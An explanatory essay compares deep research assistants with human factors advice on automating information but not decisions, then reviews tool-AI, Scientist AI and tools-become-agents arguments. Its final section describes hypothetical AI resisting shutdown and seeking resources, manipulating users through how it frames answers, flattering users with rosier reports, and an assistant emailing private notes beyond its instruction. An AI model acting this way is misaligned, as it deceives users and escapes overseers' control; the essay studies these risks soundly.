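# Deep research assistants and the advice to automate information but not decisions

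## What deep research assistants do, and the four stages of automation

A deep research assistant is an AI system that takes a question, plans a search, reads many sources over several rounds and writes a report with citations. Google launched its version on 11 December 2024 and announced it to paying subscribers of its Gemini chatbot in *Try Deep Research and our new experimental model in Gemini* (Citron, 2024). OpenAI followed on 2 February 2025 with a ChatGPT feature of the same name, which it presented in *Introducing deep research* (2025). Both companies say their assistants can do in minutes a search that would take a person hours.

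A deep research assistant stops once it has delivered its report, and the person who asked for it does any buying, sending, booking or signing. This arrangement resembles an old recommendation from human factors engineering, the study of how people and machines work together, to automate the gathering and analysis of information heavily but be more cautious about automating decisions and actions. The recommendation has conditions about reliability and risk. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) supplied the framework behind it in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, with air traffic control and aircraft cockpits in mind. Whether their categories fit a system that writes reports depends on what the system does at each step.

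### One run, from question to report

This example is adapted from the opening of the 2000 paper. A large shareholder in a listed company wants to sell a block of stock, and an investment fund has until the next morning to say whether it will buy. The fund's securities analyst must make that judgement with a few hours to work, a stack of company filings she has not read, and no settled opinion of the business. She asks a deep research assistant for a report on the company's finances, competitors and legal exposure, and on whether the block is worth buying at the price.

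The request is similar to a use Google has in mind for the product. Haas and Tadepalli (2026), in *Deep Research Max*, suggest scheduling a job overnight so that a team of analysts has due diligence reports (which cover the checks a buyer makes before a purchase) by morning.

A run often begins with questions to the user. ChatGPT may ask clarifying questions before it starts, according to OpenAI's help page *Deep research in ChatGPT*. Google's Deep Search, a related feature in its search engine, also does this, according to Google's *Use Deep Search in AI Mode for in-depth research*. Our analyst might have to specify how long the fund expects to hold the shares, since a buyer who will sell in a month needs different material from one who will hold for ten years.

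The assistant then writes a plan. In both ChatGPT and the Gemini app, the user sees the plan and can edit it before the search starts. According to Google's *Gemini Deep Research*, the system breaks the question into sub-tasks and works out which can run at the same time and which must wait for the results of others. For the block of shares, the search for lawsuits can run alongside the search for rivals' profit margins, but a comparison of valuations has to wait until the assistant has the figures. The analyst can also choose the sources at this point by uploading files, connecting a document store, or limiting the search to a list of websites.

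In the middle of a run, the assistant repeatedly searches and reads. Google says that at each step its model looks through everything it has gathered so far for gaps and discrepancies, then chooses its next move, balancing thoroughness against the computing required and how long the user will wait. OpenAI trained its model for this work on hard browsing and reasoning tasks, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results over many attempts. OpenAI says this taught the model to search in many steps and to backtrack when necessary.

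OpenAI published part of a search log that illustrates the loop. The task, taken from a public test of AI systems, was to find the one article among the conference proceedings published by the journal *Scientific Reports* in 2012 that does not mention plasmons (a kind of electron wave), and to name the nano-compound it studies. The model began with the journal's search filters. When a page failed to load, it considered looking for a cached copy. It identified four candidate papers, connected them to a materials science meeting held that spring, checked a laboratory's news archive, and later returned to broader searches for titles about graphene or oxides. The published part lists nineteen searches and page visits, and OpenAI withheld the rest to avoid giving away the answer. Much of the log is trial and error, and a person doing the same task would probably have left a similar one.

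The plan can change during the run. Suppose the analyst didn't think to ask about lawsuits, but a news story mentions one against the company. The assistant can search for the court filing, find that the parties settled, and look for the cost of the settlement in the next annual report. ChatGPT also shows the analyst its progress and lets her interrupt to narrow the focus or change the sources.

The loop ends when, in Google's description, the model determines that it has enough information, rather than after a fixed number of pages. By then Gemini may have processed hundreds of pages. It holds them in a context window (the text a model can take in at once) of a million tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses a retrieval system to fetch stored passages as needed. Most of that material cannot fit into a report of a few pages, so the model has to choose what to include.

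The assistant writes the report last. Google says Gemini identifies the main themes and inconsistencies, organizes the report, and reviews its draft several times. OpenAI's model can cite particular sentences or passages in a source. The ChatGPT report opens with a table of contents, a list of sources and a history of the search. A run usually takes five to ten minutes in Gemini, according to Google's *Use Deep Research in Gemini Apps*, and five to thirty in ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Research with ChatGPT* (2026).

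### What the products can reach in late 2026

The first version of Google's product searched the open web. The main change since then is in what the assistants can read. Gemini can now draw on the user's Gmail, Drive and Chat if the user allows it. In February 2026, OpenAI added connections to outside apps and an option to restrict a search to trusted sites. Its help page now lists subscription data services and document stores such as SharePoint among the possible sources.

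For a securities analyst, the financial connections matter most. In April 2026 Google released two versions of its assistant for software developers: a faster one for interactive use and a more thorough one, Deep Research Max, for background work. Both can connect to private data through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for linking AI models to outside data and tools. Haas and Tadepalli, writing for Google about its own product, name three large sellers of financial data, FactSet, S&P Global and PitchBook, as partners in building these connections. They also say that the newer assistant weighs conflicting evidence and draws on authoritative sources such as company filings with the US securities regulator.

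OpenAI's guide *Deep research* (2025, updated in May 2026) also recommends the tool for "high-stakes, source-heavy work" in consulting, finance and law, and lists reviewing financial statements and modelling scenarios among its uses.

What the ChatGPT assistant does with a connected app is narrower than what the app would permit. OpenAI states that deep research uses only the app's read actions and none of its write actions. It could open the analyst's notes on the company, then, but could not change them or email them to the seller. (OpenAI also sells products that do act: since August 2026 ChatGPT Work can complete tasks on some websites that require a login, as the company announced in its *ChatGPT — Release Notes*.)

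### The four stages

In Parasuraman and colleagues' simple model, a person handling information senses something, makes sense of it, decides what to do and then does it. They define a stage of automation for each of these four functions. Each stage can range from fully manual to fully automatic, so the same system can automate one stage almost completely and another hardly at all.

Information acquisition is the sensing and recording of data. The paper's basic example is radar. A civilian air traffic radar sweeps the sky in a fixed pattern, while a military one may lock on to a target it has detected. A more heavily automated system might also sort the incoming data, for instance by listing aircraft in order of priority, or highlight an aircraft that may be in trouble. Both leave all the raw data in view, whereas filtering shows the controller only some of it. A controller can make up for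 bad highlighting by looking at the rest of the screen, but she can't see an aircraft that a filter has removed.

Information analysis means drawing inferences from the data. A predictor display in a cockpit, for example, shows where a neighbouring aircraft is heading. Another aid helps controllers when two aircraft are landing on converging runways, by projecting one aircraft's approach onto the other's. The paper also includes in this stage systems that combine several variables into one value and systems that summarise data to suit the user's situation. That last description could cover much of what a deep research assistant does, although no system in 2000 could have written the summary in prose from hundreds of web pages.

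Decision selection, which the paper calls "decision and action selection", is the choice among alternatives. The paper's example is the expert system, a program that uses if-then rules to prescribe a particular choice under particular conditions, such as a route that takes a pilot around bad weather. In the paper, this stage differs from analysis because a system that selects or recommends has to assume something, explicitly or not, about the costs and values of the possible outcomes. Advice to fly around a storm assumes that avoiding the danger is worth the extra fuel and time, while a forecast of the storm contains no such assumption.

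Action implementation is carrying out the choice, and automating it means a machine replaces the person's hand or voice. One of the paper's examples is a photocopier that sorts, collates and staples. In another, an air traffic controller who has decided to pass an aircraft to the next sector of airspace presses one key, and the system makes the transfer.

### Ten levels of decision automation

The scale for the decision stage has ten levels and goes back to work by Sheridan and William Verplank in 1978. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it offers a complete set of alternatives and leaves the choice to the person. At level 4 it suggests one alternative, which the person may ignore. At level 6 it picks an alternative and carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. At level 10 it decides everything and acts without regard to the person.

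For the analyst, a level 2 system would list her options: buy the whole block, buy part of it, make a lower offer, or decline. A level 4 system would tell her to buy. A level 6 system would place the order in, say, ten minutes unless she cancelled it. A level 10 system would trade for the fund without giving her a say. Up to level 4, the person has to carry out whatever she chooses. At level 5, the computer executes its suggestion once she approves it, and at higher levels it continues to take part in the execution. The upper half of the scale therefore combines the third and fourth stages, which can cause confusion when a system advises strongly but executes nothing.

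The paper presents the four stages as a simplification. When people sense, think, decide and act, the stages depend on one another and overlap in time. A person often acts to learn something, then thinks again. The stages also overlap in a deep research run, because the assistant analyses each page before it chooses the next search.

### Where each step of a run belongs

The four stages describe functions in a particular task, which here is the analyst's task of judging a purchase. A deep research assistant selects and acts constantly during a run. It chooses one search over another, opens a page, gives up on a dead link and decides when to stop. Relative to the analyst's task, choosing a search term is part of acquiring information, just as a military radar's choice of target to track is part of sensing, and the third stage is the choice about the shares. If each of the assistant's choices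 counted as a decision in the model's sense, it would automate all four stages at a very high level, and comparing it with the old advice would be pointless.

With the task fixed in this way, most of the steps are easy to place.

| Step of the run | In the analyst's case | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifying the question | Asking how long the fund would hold the shares | Acquisition, by setting its scope |
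| Planning | Listing the filings, rivals and lawsuits to look up | Acquisition |
| Searching and reading | Opening annual reports, news stories and court records | Acquisition |
| Revising the plan | Following up a lawsuit that the plan had missed | Acquisition, guided by analysis |
| Choosing which sources to trust | Preferring audited accounts to an investors' forum | Doubtful: analysis, perhaps with some decision in it |
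| Choosing what to omit | Leaving out a settlement that looks small | Doubtful: acquisition, analysis or decision |
| Synthesising and citing | Comparing growth, debt and margins with those of rivals | Analysis |
| Writing a recommendation | Advising the fund to buy | Doubtful as part of a research report; decision selection by the authors' criterion |
| Placing the order | Left to the analyst and her fund | Action implementation |

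Choosing which sources to trust involves estimating how likely a statement is to be true, which is analysis. OpenAI warned at launch that its assistant "may struggle with distinguishing authoritative information from rumours", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Unveils AI Research Tool After DeepSeek Disruption*. The step is hard to place because it also requires a threshold for how likely a claim must be before the assistant includes it. Suppose an anonymous post claims that the company's largest customer is about to leave. An assistant may rate the claim as unlikely and drop it, or rate it as equally unlikely and keep it because a buyer of a large block would want to hear of even a small chance. The two choices rest on different assumptions about which error would harm the buyer more, and in the four-stage model such assumptions mark the third stage.

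Omission is even harder to assign to a stage. Much of it would count as filtering, which the 2000 paper places under acquisition, and Google advertises Deep Research to Pixel phone owners as "filtering out the noise". But a radar filter follows a rule that an engineer wrote in advance, such as an altitude limit, and a controller can learn that rule. A research assistant filters by relevance to the question, and what is relevant to "is this block worth buying?" depends on what would count for or against buying. If the assistant leaves out the settlement because the sum is small beside the company's profits, it has made an inference about size and an assumption about how much a buyer minds lawsuits. Omission therefore seems to belong partly to three stages, in proportions that vary from case to case.

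A recommendation is easier to classify. Advice to buy the block assumes something about how the fund values a gain against a loss, so by the paper's criterion it belongs to decision selection. It is at level 4 if the report recommends one option and at level 3 if it narrows the options to a few. It is less clear whether recommending is part of what a deep research assistant does or an extra that some users request.

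The developers' material suggests that deep research assistants routinely give recommendations. Citron's launch announcement uses the example of an entrepreneur who wants recommendations for where to open a business. OpenAI's guide to research with ChatGPT includes a model prompt asking for three to five "actionable insights", and its workplace guide includes one asking for a scorecard that compares two vendors. The longest sample report on OpenAI's launch page answers a request for data on phone use and language learning in twenty countries and for advice on where to launch an iPhone translation app. After two tables of figures, the report names Japan, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia as the top choices and puts Mexico and Brazil in a second tier.

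That ranking illustrates the authors' criterion. It depends heavily on the share of a country's phones that are iPhones, about 60 per cent in Canada and 18 per cent in Brazil. According to the same report, Brazil and Mexico are so populous that they have tens of millions of iPhone users, and a company that cared more about the number of possible customers than market share might well have put Brazil above Canada. Both orderings fit the figures in the tables. The user had asked for advice without stating what the company wanted, so the advice had to rest on an assumption about that.

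Our analyst is in the same position. The first part of her request covered finances, competitors and legal exposure. A report on these could have stayed within acquisition and analysis, apart from the doubtful choices about what to trust and what to omit. The second part asked whether the block is worth buying at the price. An assistant that answers this directly has moved into the third stage, even though it cannot place the order.

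## The case for automating information and leaving the decision to people

Human factors researchers would worry more about the analyst asking whether to buy than about her asking for an account of the company. They would worry less about the quality of the advice than about what a person does after receiving it, which matters most when the machine is wrong.

### Why a wrong fact should cost less than a wrong recommendation

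Suppose the assistant misses a loan that the company took out through a subsidiary, so the report understates the company's debt. If the report contains only findings, the analyst still has to work out whether the price is fair. She will compare the debt with earnings and interest payments, and she may notice that the company pays far more interest than a debt of that size would require, go back to the filings, and find the loan. If the report opens with advice to buy, she can finish her task without comparing the debt with the interest, and so miss that chance to catch the mistake.

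Parasuraman and colleagues make a general version of this argument in their 2000 paper. People tend to lose track of changes that someone or something else controls. A person who has to decide must keep weighing the evidence, which keeps her understanding of the situation current. If she is given a decision instead, her understanding can go out of date, and she loses practice at judging. An analyst who has approved two hundred recommendations may not know how much debt is normal in an industry, as she would if she had judged two hundred companies herself, so she is less likely to spot an error even when she looks for one.

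The paper lists a third problem, complacency, which in this field means checking a system too little because it has usually been right. It is worst when people are doing several tasks at once, as an analyst with a deadline the next morning probably is.

A recommendation can be wrong in more ways than a finding can, because it also depends on an assumption about what the user wants. If the assistant assumes that a fund can hold shares for ten years when it must sell them within one, the advice may be bad even if every figure in the report is correct. Comparing the figures with one another would not reveal the mistake.

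The argument has a limit, though. The analyst caught the missing loan only because the report also gave the interest payments. If the assistant had taken both numbers from the same faulty source, they would have agreed, and she would have based her decision on the error. Wrong information does less harm when the reader has something independent to compare it with and enough time to do so. Parasuraman and colleagues attached conditions to their advice that address part of this problem.

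### What the 2000 paper advises

In the paper's procedure, a designer proposes a level of automation for each stage and asks how it would affect the user's workload, awareness, vigilance and skill. She then considers how reliable the system is and how much harm a wrong outcome would cause, and revises the proposal.

They accept high levels of automation for acquiring and analysing information if the system has been shown to be reliable. They think people can benefit from an imperfect system too, but only if the user knows roughly how unreliable it is and can still get at the raw data. This is why they prefer highlighting to filtering. An analyst can still find a seventh filing that matters if the assistant highlights six in a list of two hundred, but not if it only provides a summary of those six.

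For decisions, the acceptable level of automation depends on risk, meaning how bad an error would be and how likely it is. The paper allows high levels only where the risk is low. In riskier situations the system may suggest a preferred option but should not carry it out, which is level 4 on the ten-level scale. In the paper's example, where a group of aircraft is converging on one point, the system can offer the controller ways to separate them, but the controller chooses.

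If designers automate a risky decision more heavily, the paper recommends that a person keep some part in carrying it out, so that she has a last chance to reconsider. It makes an exception for emergencies that unfold too fast for a person to respond, such as a combat aircraft about to hit the ground, but that exception doesn't cover a fund that has until morning to answer.

A shorter version of this advice, "automate the early stages only", is stricter than the original about recommendations. Buying a large block of shares is risky, but Parasuraman and colleagues would let the assistant tell the analyst to buy, as long as she can ignore the suggestion and the fund places the order itself. The short version is also looser about information, because it would permit any report that contained only findings, however unreliable or hard to trace back to the filings they were. By the paper's standard,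 such a report could be less acceptable than a recommendation from a system with a proven record.

The same point applies to a developer who defends an assistant by saying that it takes no actions. This defence addresses the paper's limit on automating decisions but not its conditions for automating information. Measurement is needed to tell whether the assistant's reports are reliable enough to meet those conditions.

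### Experiments with status and command displays

The paper acknowledged that there was little evidence at the time that wrong advice does more harm than wrong information. It could cite only one experiment that had compared the two directly, by Crocoll and Coury (1990). In that experiment, one kind of aid told people the status of what they were dealing with, and the other recommended what to do. Both helped equally when they were perfectly reliable. When they were unreliable, wrong recommendations hurt performance much more than wrong status information did.

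A flight-simulator experiment published in 2001 tested the idea on 27 pilots, who each flew 20 approaches on which the aircraft ran into icing. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that described the icing, and nine had a command display that gave instructions for responding to it. From one approach to the next, the researchers varied whether the aid was accurate, whether the pilot was familiar with that kind of icing, when the ice began to form and how the pilot used the autopilot.

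Accurate information from either display helped the pilots handle the ice. When the information was inaccurate, pilots with an aid did worse than pilots without one, especially with command displays and in unfamiliar icing. The researchers concluded that status displays may be better for high-risk work unless designers can assume perfect reliability.

So the status display was safer than the command display, but both could do harm. The result for unfamiliar icing is also worrying for users of deep research assistants, who often turn to them for subjects they don't know well. Our analyst has never read these filings, so she is closer to the pilots facing unfamiliar icing. Unlike a pilot on approach, though, she has a few hours and can open another document. The experiment had nine pilots in each group, so it gives only a rough estimate of the size of the difference between the displays.

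*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), another aviation experiment, compared partial with full automation. A computer located and identified a target, and in the partial condition the pilot still controlled the weapon's release. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring measure in that condition than when the computer did everything, which fits the claim that having to decide keeps people alert. But full automation took away both the decision and the action, so the result can't show how much harm a recommendation alone would have done.

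### Crossing from analysis to decision

The broadest evidence comes from a 2014 meta-analysis, which statistically combined the results of 18 experiments. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) summarise their findings from it in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. While the automation worked, more of it improved performance and reduced workload. When it failed, people who had relied on more automation did worse and had been less aware of the situation. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

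The meta-analysis ranked the aids in each experiment from least to most automated and measured how closely that ranking matched the ranking of people's performance. A score of +1 means performance rose with every step up in automation, −1 means it fell with every step, and 0 means no relationship. Across all the experiments with the relevant measures, the average score was +0.51 while the automation worked and −0.34 after it broke down.

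Six of the experiments compared an aid that only analysed information with one that also helped select an action. The trade-off was much sharper in those six, at +0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it broke down. The researchers suggest that memory partly explains this. People remember things better when they produce them themselves, so someone who has been choosing actions all along is better prepared to take over.

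The score of −0.90 seems to come from only two experiments, which scored −0.82 and −1. The other four do not appear to have measured performance after a breakdown. The researchers also looked for this boundary after they had the overall results, and their ranking method records whether an effect was statistically significant but not how large it was.

The score also comes from experiments in which a breakdown meant that the aid stopped working and people had to do the task by hand. The equivalent for an analyst would be an outage on the night of her deadline. The failure she should fear most is a fluent report with a serious mistake in it, and the icing experiment is a better guide to that, even though it is much smaller.

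The researchers found no amount of automation that brought benefits without risk. The risk grew with each step, and seemed to grow most in going from automating analysis to automating decisions. On their account, stopping automation before the decision keeps the risk fairly low but does not remove it.

### Aids that point people the wrong way

The 2000 paper itself contains some of the evidence against treating the early stages as safe. Parasuraman and colleagues describe a simulated air-to-ground targeting task in which a cue showed pilots where to look. Pilots were worse at detecting the target when the cue pointed away from it, even though the experimenters had told them the cue was not perfectly reliable. The paper also cites research in which people with automated cues paid too little attention to the parts of a display that the cues didn't mark.

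A cue is about as modest as automation gets. It recommends no action and, unlike a filter, leaves everything else in view. The pilots also knew it could be wrong. The task therefore nearly met both of the paper's conditions for using imperfect information automation, yet the aid still misled people. A general warning may not help much because it doesn't indicate which cue to distrust.

A research report directs attention in a similar way. If the analyst's report covers profit margins, rivals and one settled lawsuit, she will probably read more about those. If the assistant left out a pension dispute, she may be able to find it in the filings, but she has no particular reason to look. She noticed a mismatch in the interest payments, but she is unlikely to notice an omission that way, because it often leaves nothing in the report for other information to contradict.

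These studies didn't compare wrong cues with wrong recommendations, so they don't show that the two are equally harmful. A recommendation based on the incomplete report would have the same gap and would also give the analyst a reason to stop reading. But the results count against the idea that an assistant is safe as long as it only provides information. Parasuraman and colleagues similarly concluded that complacency can arise with either kind of automation, though the little evidence they had suggested that it does more damage when the machine helps to decide.

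### Whether the effect appears in real work

Most participants in the 18 experiments were students. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) argue that we can learn little from the results about professionals in complex workplaces. They have spent years running realistic simulator studies of industrial process control. They took the four experiments whose participants were not students and added one of their own, scored by the same method.

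| Participants | Performance while the aid worked | Performance after it broke down | Awareness of the situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military personnel working outside their speciality | −0.82 | No figure | 0 |
| Active-duty military personnel on a futuristic task | 0 | No figure | 0 |
| Air traffic controllers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Airline pilots in the icing experiment | +1 | No figure | No figure |
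| Licensed nuclear plant operators | 0 | No figure | +1 |

If the lumberjack effect held in these settings, the first column of scores would be positive and the other two negative. Only the pilots' score fits this pattern. Jamieson and Skraaning conclude that there is little evidence for the effect in complex work, although they accept that it may predict performance in simpler settings.

The table is weaker evidence against the old advice than it first appears. Only the controllers' experiment has a score for performance after a breakdown, so the table provides almost no evidence on the harmful half of the trade-off. It also has no column for the effects of wrong information from an aid, which was the main subject of the icing experiment. That experiment was a fairly realistic comparison of the two kinds of aid, using airline pilots in a full simulator, and its results favoured the status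 display.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, then reported a test in which licensed nuclear crews carried out realistic procedures with different amounts of automation in a full-scale control room simulator. The crews' awareness of the situation rose as automation increased, which is the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. The researchers did not find the expected changes in workload or in how the crews coped with failure.

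Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had tested the wrong kind of failure. The automation was a computer system that guided crews through test procedures for the plant's pressure relief system. In the failure scenario, a valve did not close, but the computer system kept working. A good aid might well help people deal with a fault in the plant, but this would not show what happens when the aid itself gives a wrong instruction.

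For our analyst, the nuclear result suggests that more automation need not make her worse at noticing that a company is in trouble, provided the assistant is working properly. It doesn't show what would happen if the company were healthy and the report wrong.

Wickens and colleagues also objected to how the experiment measured awareness. The questionnaire asked operators which readings were important, and an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Each condition had only eight crews, which may be too few to detect a real difference. The operators also reported more trouble staying involved as automation increased, as the lumberjack effect would predict.

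Another objection was that the experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between performance when the automation works and when it fails. Wickens and colleagues quote the published paper as saying so. Yet the earlier table gives the nuclear operators a score of 0 for routine performance. If the two publications describe the same experiment, as they seem to, that 0 should be given little weight.

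The critics did not accept that their null results were uninformative, and they suspect that the effect is too small to matter outside the laboratory. They have also argued that researchers define failure too narrowly. Automation can work as designed and still do harm because a sensor feeds it false data, as happened on the Boeing 737 MAX. A deep research assistant that faithfully summarises a misleading press release would fail similarly. Experiments ought to include such failures, but the nuclear experiment did not test them.

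Wickens and colleagues concede that realistic studies with real operators are scarce, and they say it is an open question whether their model applies to such work. But laboratory results may also understate the risk of missed failures. People often miss the first failure of an automated system and get better at catching later ones, and most experiments include several failures in a session. Someone whose assistant has given her good reports for months may do worse than the participants did.

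### The quarrel over levels

Some of the same researchers doubt that anyone should sort automation into levels. David Kaber of North Carolina State University, who helped develop one such scale, wrote the opening paper for a journal issue on the subject. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* reports that he acknowledged several criticisms, including that levels do not show who is responsible for the outcome.

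Kaber still wants to keep levels of automation and make them finer. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, he admits that experiments have produced inconsistent results but thinks that levels are handy and that researchers have nothing better to offer designers. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that researchers have had 65 years to show that the idea works, and that the lack of a replacement is a poor reason to keep a theory that predicts badly.

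Their most persuasive examples come from industry. They quote a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which says that several airlines' policies first defined automation as a strict hierarchy of levels. The airlines found that pilots use the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features in many combinations, which don't form a ranking from less automated to more. The airlines then rewrote their policies to let pilots choose whatever combination suited the situation. At a 2014 workshop on oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found levels useful, and nobody said yes.

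Jamieson and Skraaning also complain that thinking in levels leaves out practical questions. When they worked on highly automated nuclear plants, they found no useful guidance in the research on levels about whether a crew should deal with many separate automated systems or a single one that coordinated the rest, or whether one operator or the whole crew should interact with it.

This criticism weakens the ten-level scale more than the advice about decisions. The advice depends only on the distinction between telling someone what the situation is and telling them what to do, and the icing experiment tested that distinction without using a scale of levels.

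But the airlines' experience is still relevant, because people can use the same deep research assistant in different ways. One analyst might ask only for the accounts and the court records, so the report works something like a status display. A colleague might ask whether to buy and read only the answer. Their fund could not tell from the product's level of automation which of them was more exposed to a mistake.

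## The case that a system which only answers is safer than one that acts

Human factors researchers want to know whether an analyst will still decide well when her assistant is wrong. Some people who study the risks of advanced AI also prefer systems that only inform, but their reason is to limit what the system itself can do. Both groups use the word "safe", but a design can be safe in only one of these senses.

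Suppose the fund's assistant can read filings but can't send, buy or change anything. It misses the subsidiary's loan, its report opens with advice to buy, and the analyst follows the advice. The fund makes a bad purchase even though the limits on the system worked. A different assistant might set out the evidence on both sides, link every figure to its filing and recommend nothing, but have permission to send email from the analyst's account. She could reach a sound decision with its help, then find that it had misread an instruction and emailed the seller her notes on the price.

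### Tool AI

Holden Karnofsky made the argument while he helped run GiveWell, which evaluates charities. His *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) explained why GiveWell would not recommend a charity that hoped to give a future superhuman AI goals compatible with human ones. He thought such a system would be extremely dangerous even if its designers did their best, and he put the chance of a catastrophe above 90 per cent if they switched it on and let it reshape the world. Complex plans usually fail without feedback, he argued, and this one would risk everything on an untested theory.

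He preferred what he called a tool, and his example was Google Maps. It scores possible routes and shows the best one. A driver who dislikes that route can change the settings or ignore it.

In Karnofsky's scheme, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would score best on some measure, given the available data. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool shows the user the action, its likely consequences and other actions that scored well. He thought programmers could separate the calculation from the execution in most software, and that the software would still be extremely useful without the execution.

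For our analyst, the measure might be the fund's expected return over a year. A tool would rank buying the whole block, buying half and declining, and show the predicted results of each. If she noticed the ranking assumed a one-year holding, she could change the period to three months and run it again. A mistake in the system's goal or its picture of the world would do no damage until someone acted on it, so she would have a chance to catch it first. Karnofsky also saw no reason to expect a tool to deceive her. It might misinterpret the question and rank the wrong action first, but it would have no goal that deceiving her would advance.

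A tool of this kind gives advice, so it automates decision selection and leaves out only one of the four stages, action implementation. Karnofsky's argument therefore gives no reason to object to a report that opens by recommending "buy".

### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter design called Scientist AI. They worry that a very capable system with almost any goal would have reason to avoid being switched off and to gain resources, because both would help it reach that goal.

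They argue that an AI needs three properties to be dangerous in this way: intelligence, goals, and what they call affordances, the range of things it can do in the world. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but cannot move, may be very intelligent but has no affordances. Removing any one of the three should prevent most ways of losing control of an AI. Their design removes goals and also keeps affordances to a minimum, in case one of the limits fails.

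Scientist AI would have two parts. One proposes explanations for the data and gives more weight to those that are simple and fit well. The other answers questions by averaging over the explanations. Suppose the analyst's company pays surprisingly high interest, and the system gives a 60 per cent chance that the company has a hidden loan and a 40 per cent chance that it paid a one-off fee. If the risk of default within a year is 10 per cent with the loan and 1 per cent without it, the system should answer 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1, or 6.4 per cent. A system that settled on one explanation would report 10 or 1 per cent, and either answer would be overconfident.

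In principle, each question has only one correct probability, given the data and the explanations. Training would push the system towards that probability, leaving it no freedom to choose an answer for its effect on the reader.

Bengio and colleagues also have a test for whether a system has goals. A program that only estimates which label fits a picture has no goals, but if its designers make it count errors on one label twice as heavily, it has a preference. This is close to the criterion that Parasuraman and colleagues used to separate analysis from decision selection. Scientist AI could give the analyst an estimate of 6.4 per cent for the risk of default, but someone at the fund would have to decide whether that was too high.

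Bengio and colleagues concede that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by asking it what to do, doing it, reporting the result and asking again. Software could run the same loop without a person. A person in the loop can stop it by considering each answer and refusing to act on one, but only slows it down if they carry out every answer.

Today's deep research assistants fit neither proposal exactly. Karnofsky's tool works from a fixed set of data, although he allows it a few safe, predetermined ways of collecting more, such as querying Google. An assistant that chooses dozens of its own searches relies heavily on that exception.

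The assistants are further from Scientist AI. OpenAI trained its model with rewards for good results, and Bengio and colleagues regard such training as one of the usual ways language models acquire goals. A deep research assistant therefore has only one of the two protections Bengio and colleagues propose, the limit on what it can do. They offer Scientist AI as a research plan and say that researchers have so far tried the methods behind it only on small, specialised problems.

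### Whether a useful tool stays a tool

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2012), who worked at the charity that Karnofsky had criticised, doubted in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* that an advanced system would be simple or safe just because it didn't carry out its plans. He pointed out that "show the user the plan" is easy to say in English but hard to program. The system would have to choose among many possible explanations of a plan, and to choose well it would have to predict what each one would make the user believe. A system that chooses its words by their effect on a person could manipulate as well as inform.

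He borrowed an example from a commenter. A patient asks the system for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system replies that the patient will certainly die soon, and in despair he takes his own life. This gets rid of the disease at no cost, although the system only answered a question.

Yudkowsky also questioned how much a person's approval would add. The full reason for a move by the chess computer Deep Blue was a tree of billions of possible continuations. If an AI offered a DNA sequence for a protein that would cure cancer, people might be unable to confirm that the protein would fold as promised. He admitted, though, that he had not got far in working out exactly what human approval gains.

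In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen argues that people will abandon tools even if tools are safer. Gwern gives the example of a trading system in which a human overseer accounts for half the delay, so faster software can at most double the speed of the whole process. Similarly, if the assistant takes thirty minutes and the analyst takes three hours, an instant assistant would shorten the job by only a seventh, while removing the analyst would shorten it by six sevenths.

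Gwern also argues that agency makes a system better at finding things out. A system that can choose which data to collect, and when to stop, will usually learn more for the same effort than one that works through whatever it is given. Deep research assistants partly support this, since much of their value comes from choosing each search based on what the last one found. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), the company's account of its safety testing, calls the product a "new agentic capability".

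But a system can be free to search widely without being free to change much. The analyst's assistant can look for a lawsuit without having permission to trade. Karnofsky expected the objection about data collection, and suggested that people review a tool's proposals for gathering data and drop particular checks only after these had proved unnecessary. The developers of deep research assistants have in effect dropped the check on each search. This assumes that reading is harmless, and some incidents suggest that it isn't always.

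*Tools want to become agents* describes a hypothetical user who asks a tool for the best plan that uses only the resources she controls. The AI is one of those resources, so the best plan may be to set it to work as an agent. But that would still be a suggestion, and she could turn it down.

Gwern predicts that people will choose agents for economic reasons, but a tool does not become less safe because an agent outsells it. Karnofsky similarly thought that developers who might release an agent to gain power over rivals would be ignoring ordinary caution, and that the remedy was security measures to stop them. Bengio and colleagues accept that companies may build agents anyway, so they also want Scientist AI to check agents' proposed actions. Still, the commercial pressure is real, and companies already sell research and action side by side.

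Yudkowsky's worry about manipulation is harder to answer, and Bengio and colleagues take it seriously. For example, an election forecast can change the result of the election. Bengio and colleagues propose asking Scientist AI what would happen in an imagined world where its answers had no influence, so that it could not gain accuracy by making its own forecast come true.

For now, the disease example applies only to systems far more capable than a deep research assistant, because it requires foreseeing how a particular reader will react and choosing words to bring about a distant result. A milder form of the problem is more relevant to current assistants. Developers train general-purpose models partly on what human raters like, and an answer can please a rater without being right. An analyst who clearly hopes to buy might therefore get a slightly rosier report, without the system planning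 to influence the decision.

Yudkowsky's point about taking answers on faith also applies here in a weaker form. The analyst can look up a figure from an annual report, which she couldn't do with a folded protein, but she can't look up everything in hundreds of pages before morning. Gwern adds that people check a tool less as they come to trust it, the complacency that human factors researchers had already described in pilots and controllers.

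One of his examples shows that a system can affect the world through its answers alone. Google Maps gives directions to so many drivers that it can change the traffic, sometimes for the worse. If forty funds asked the same assistant about the same shares and followed the same advice, they could move the price, even though the assistant placed no orders.

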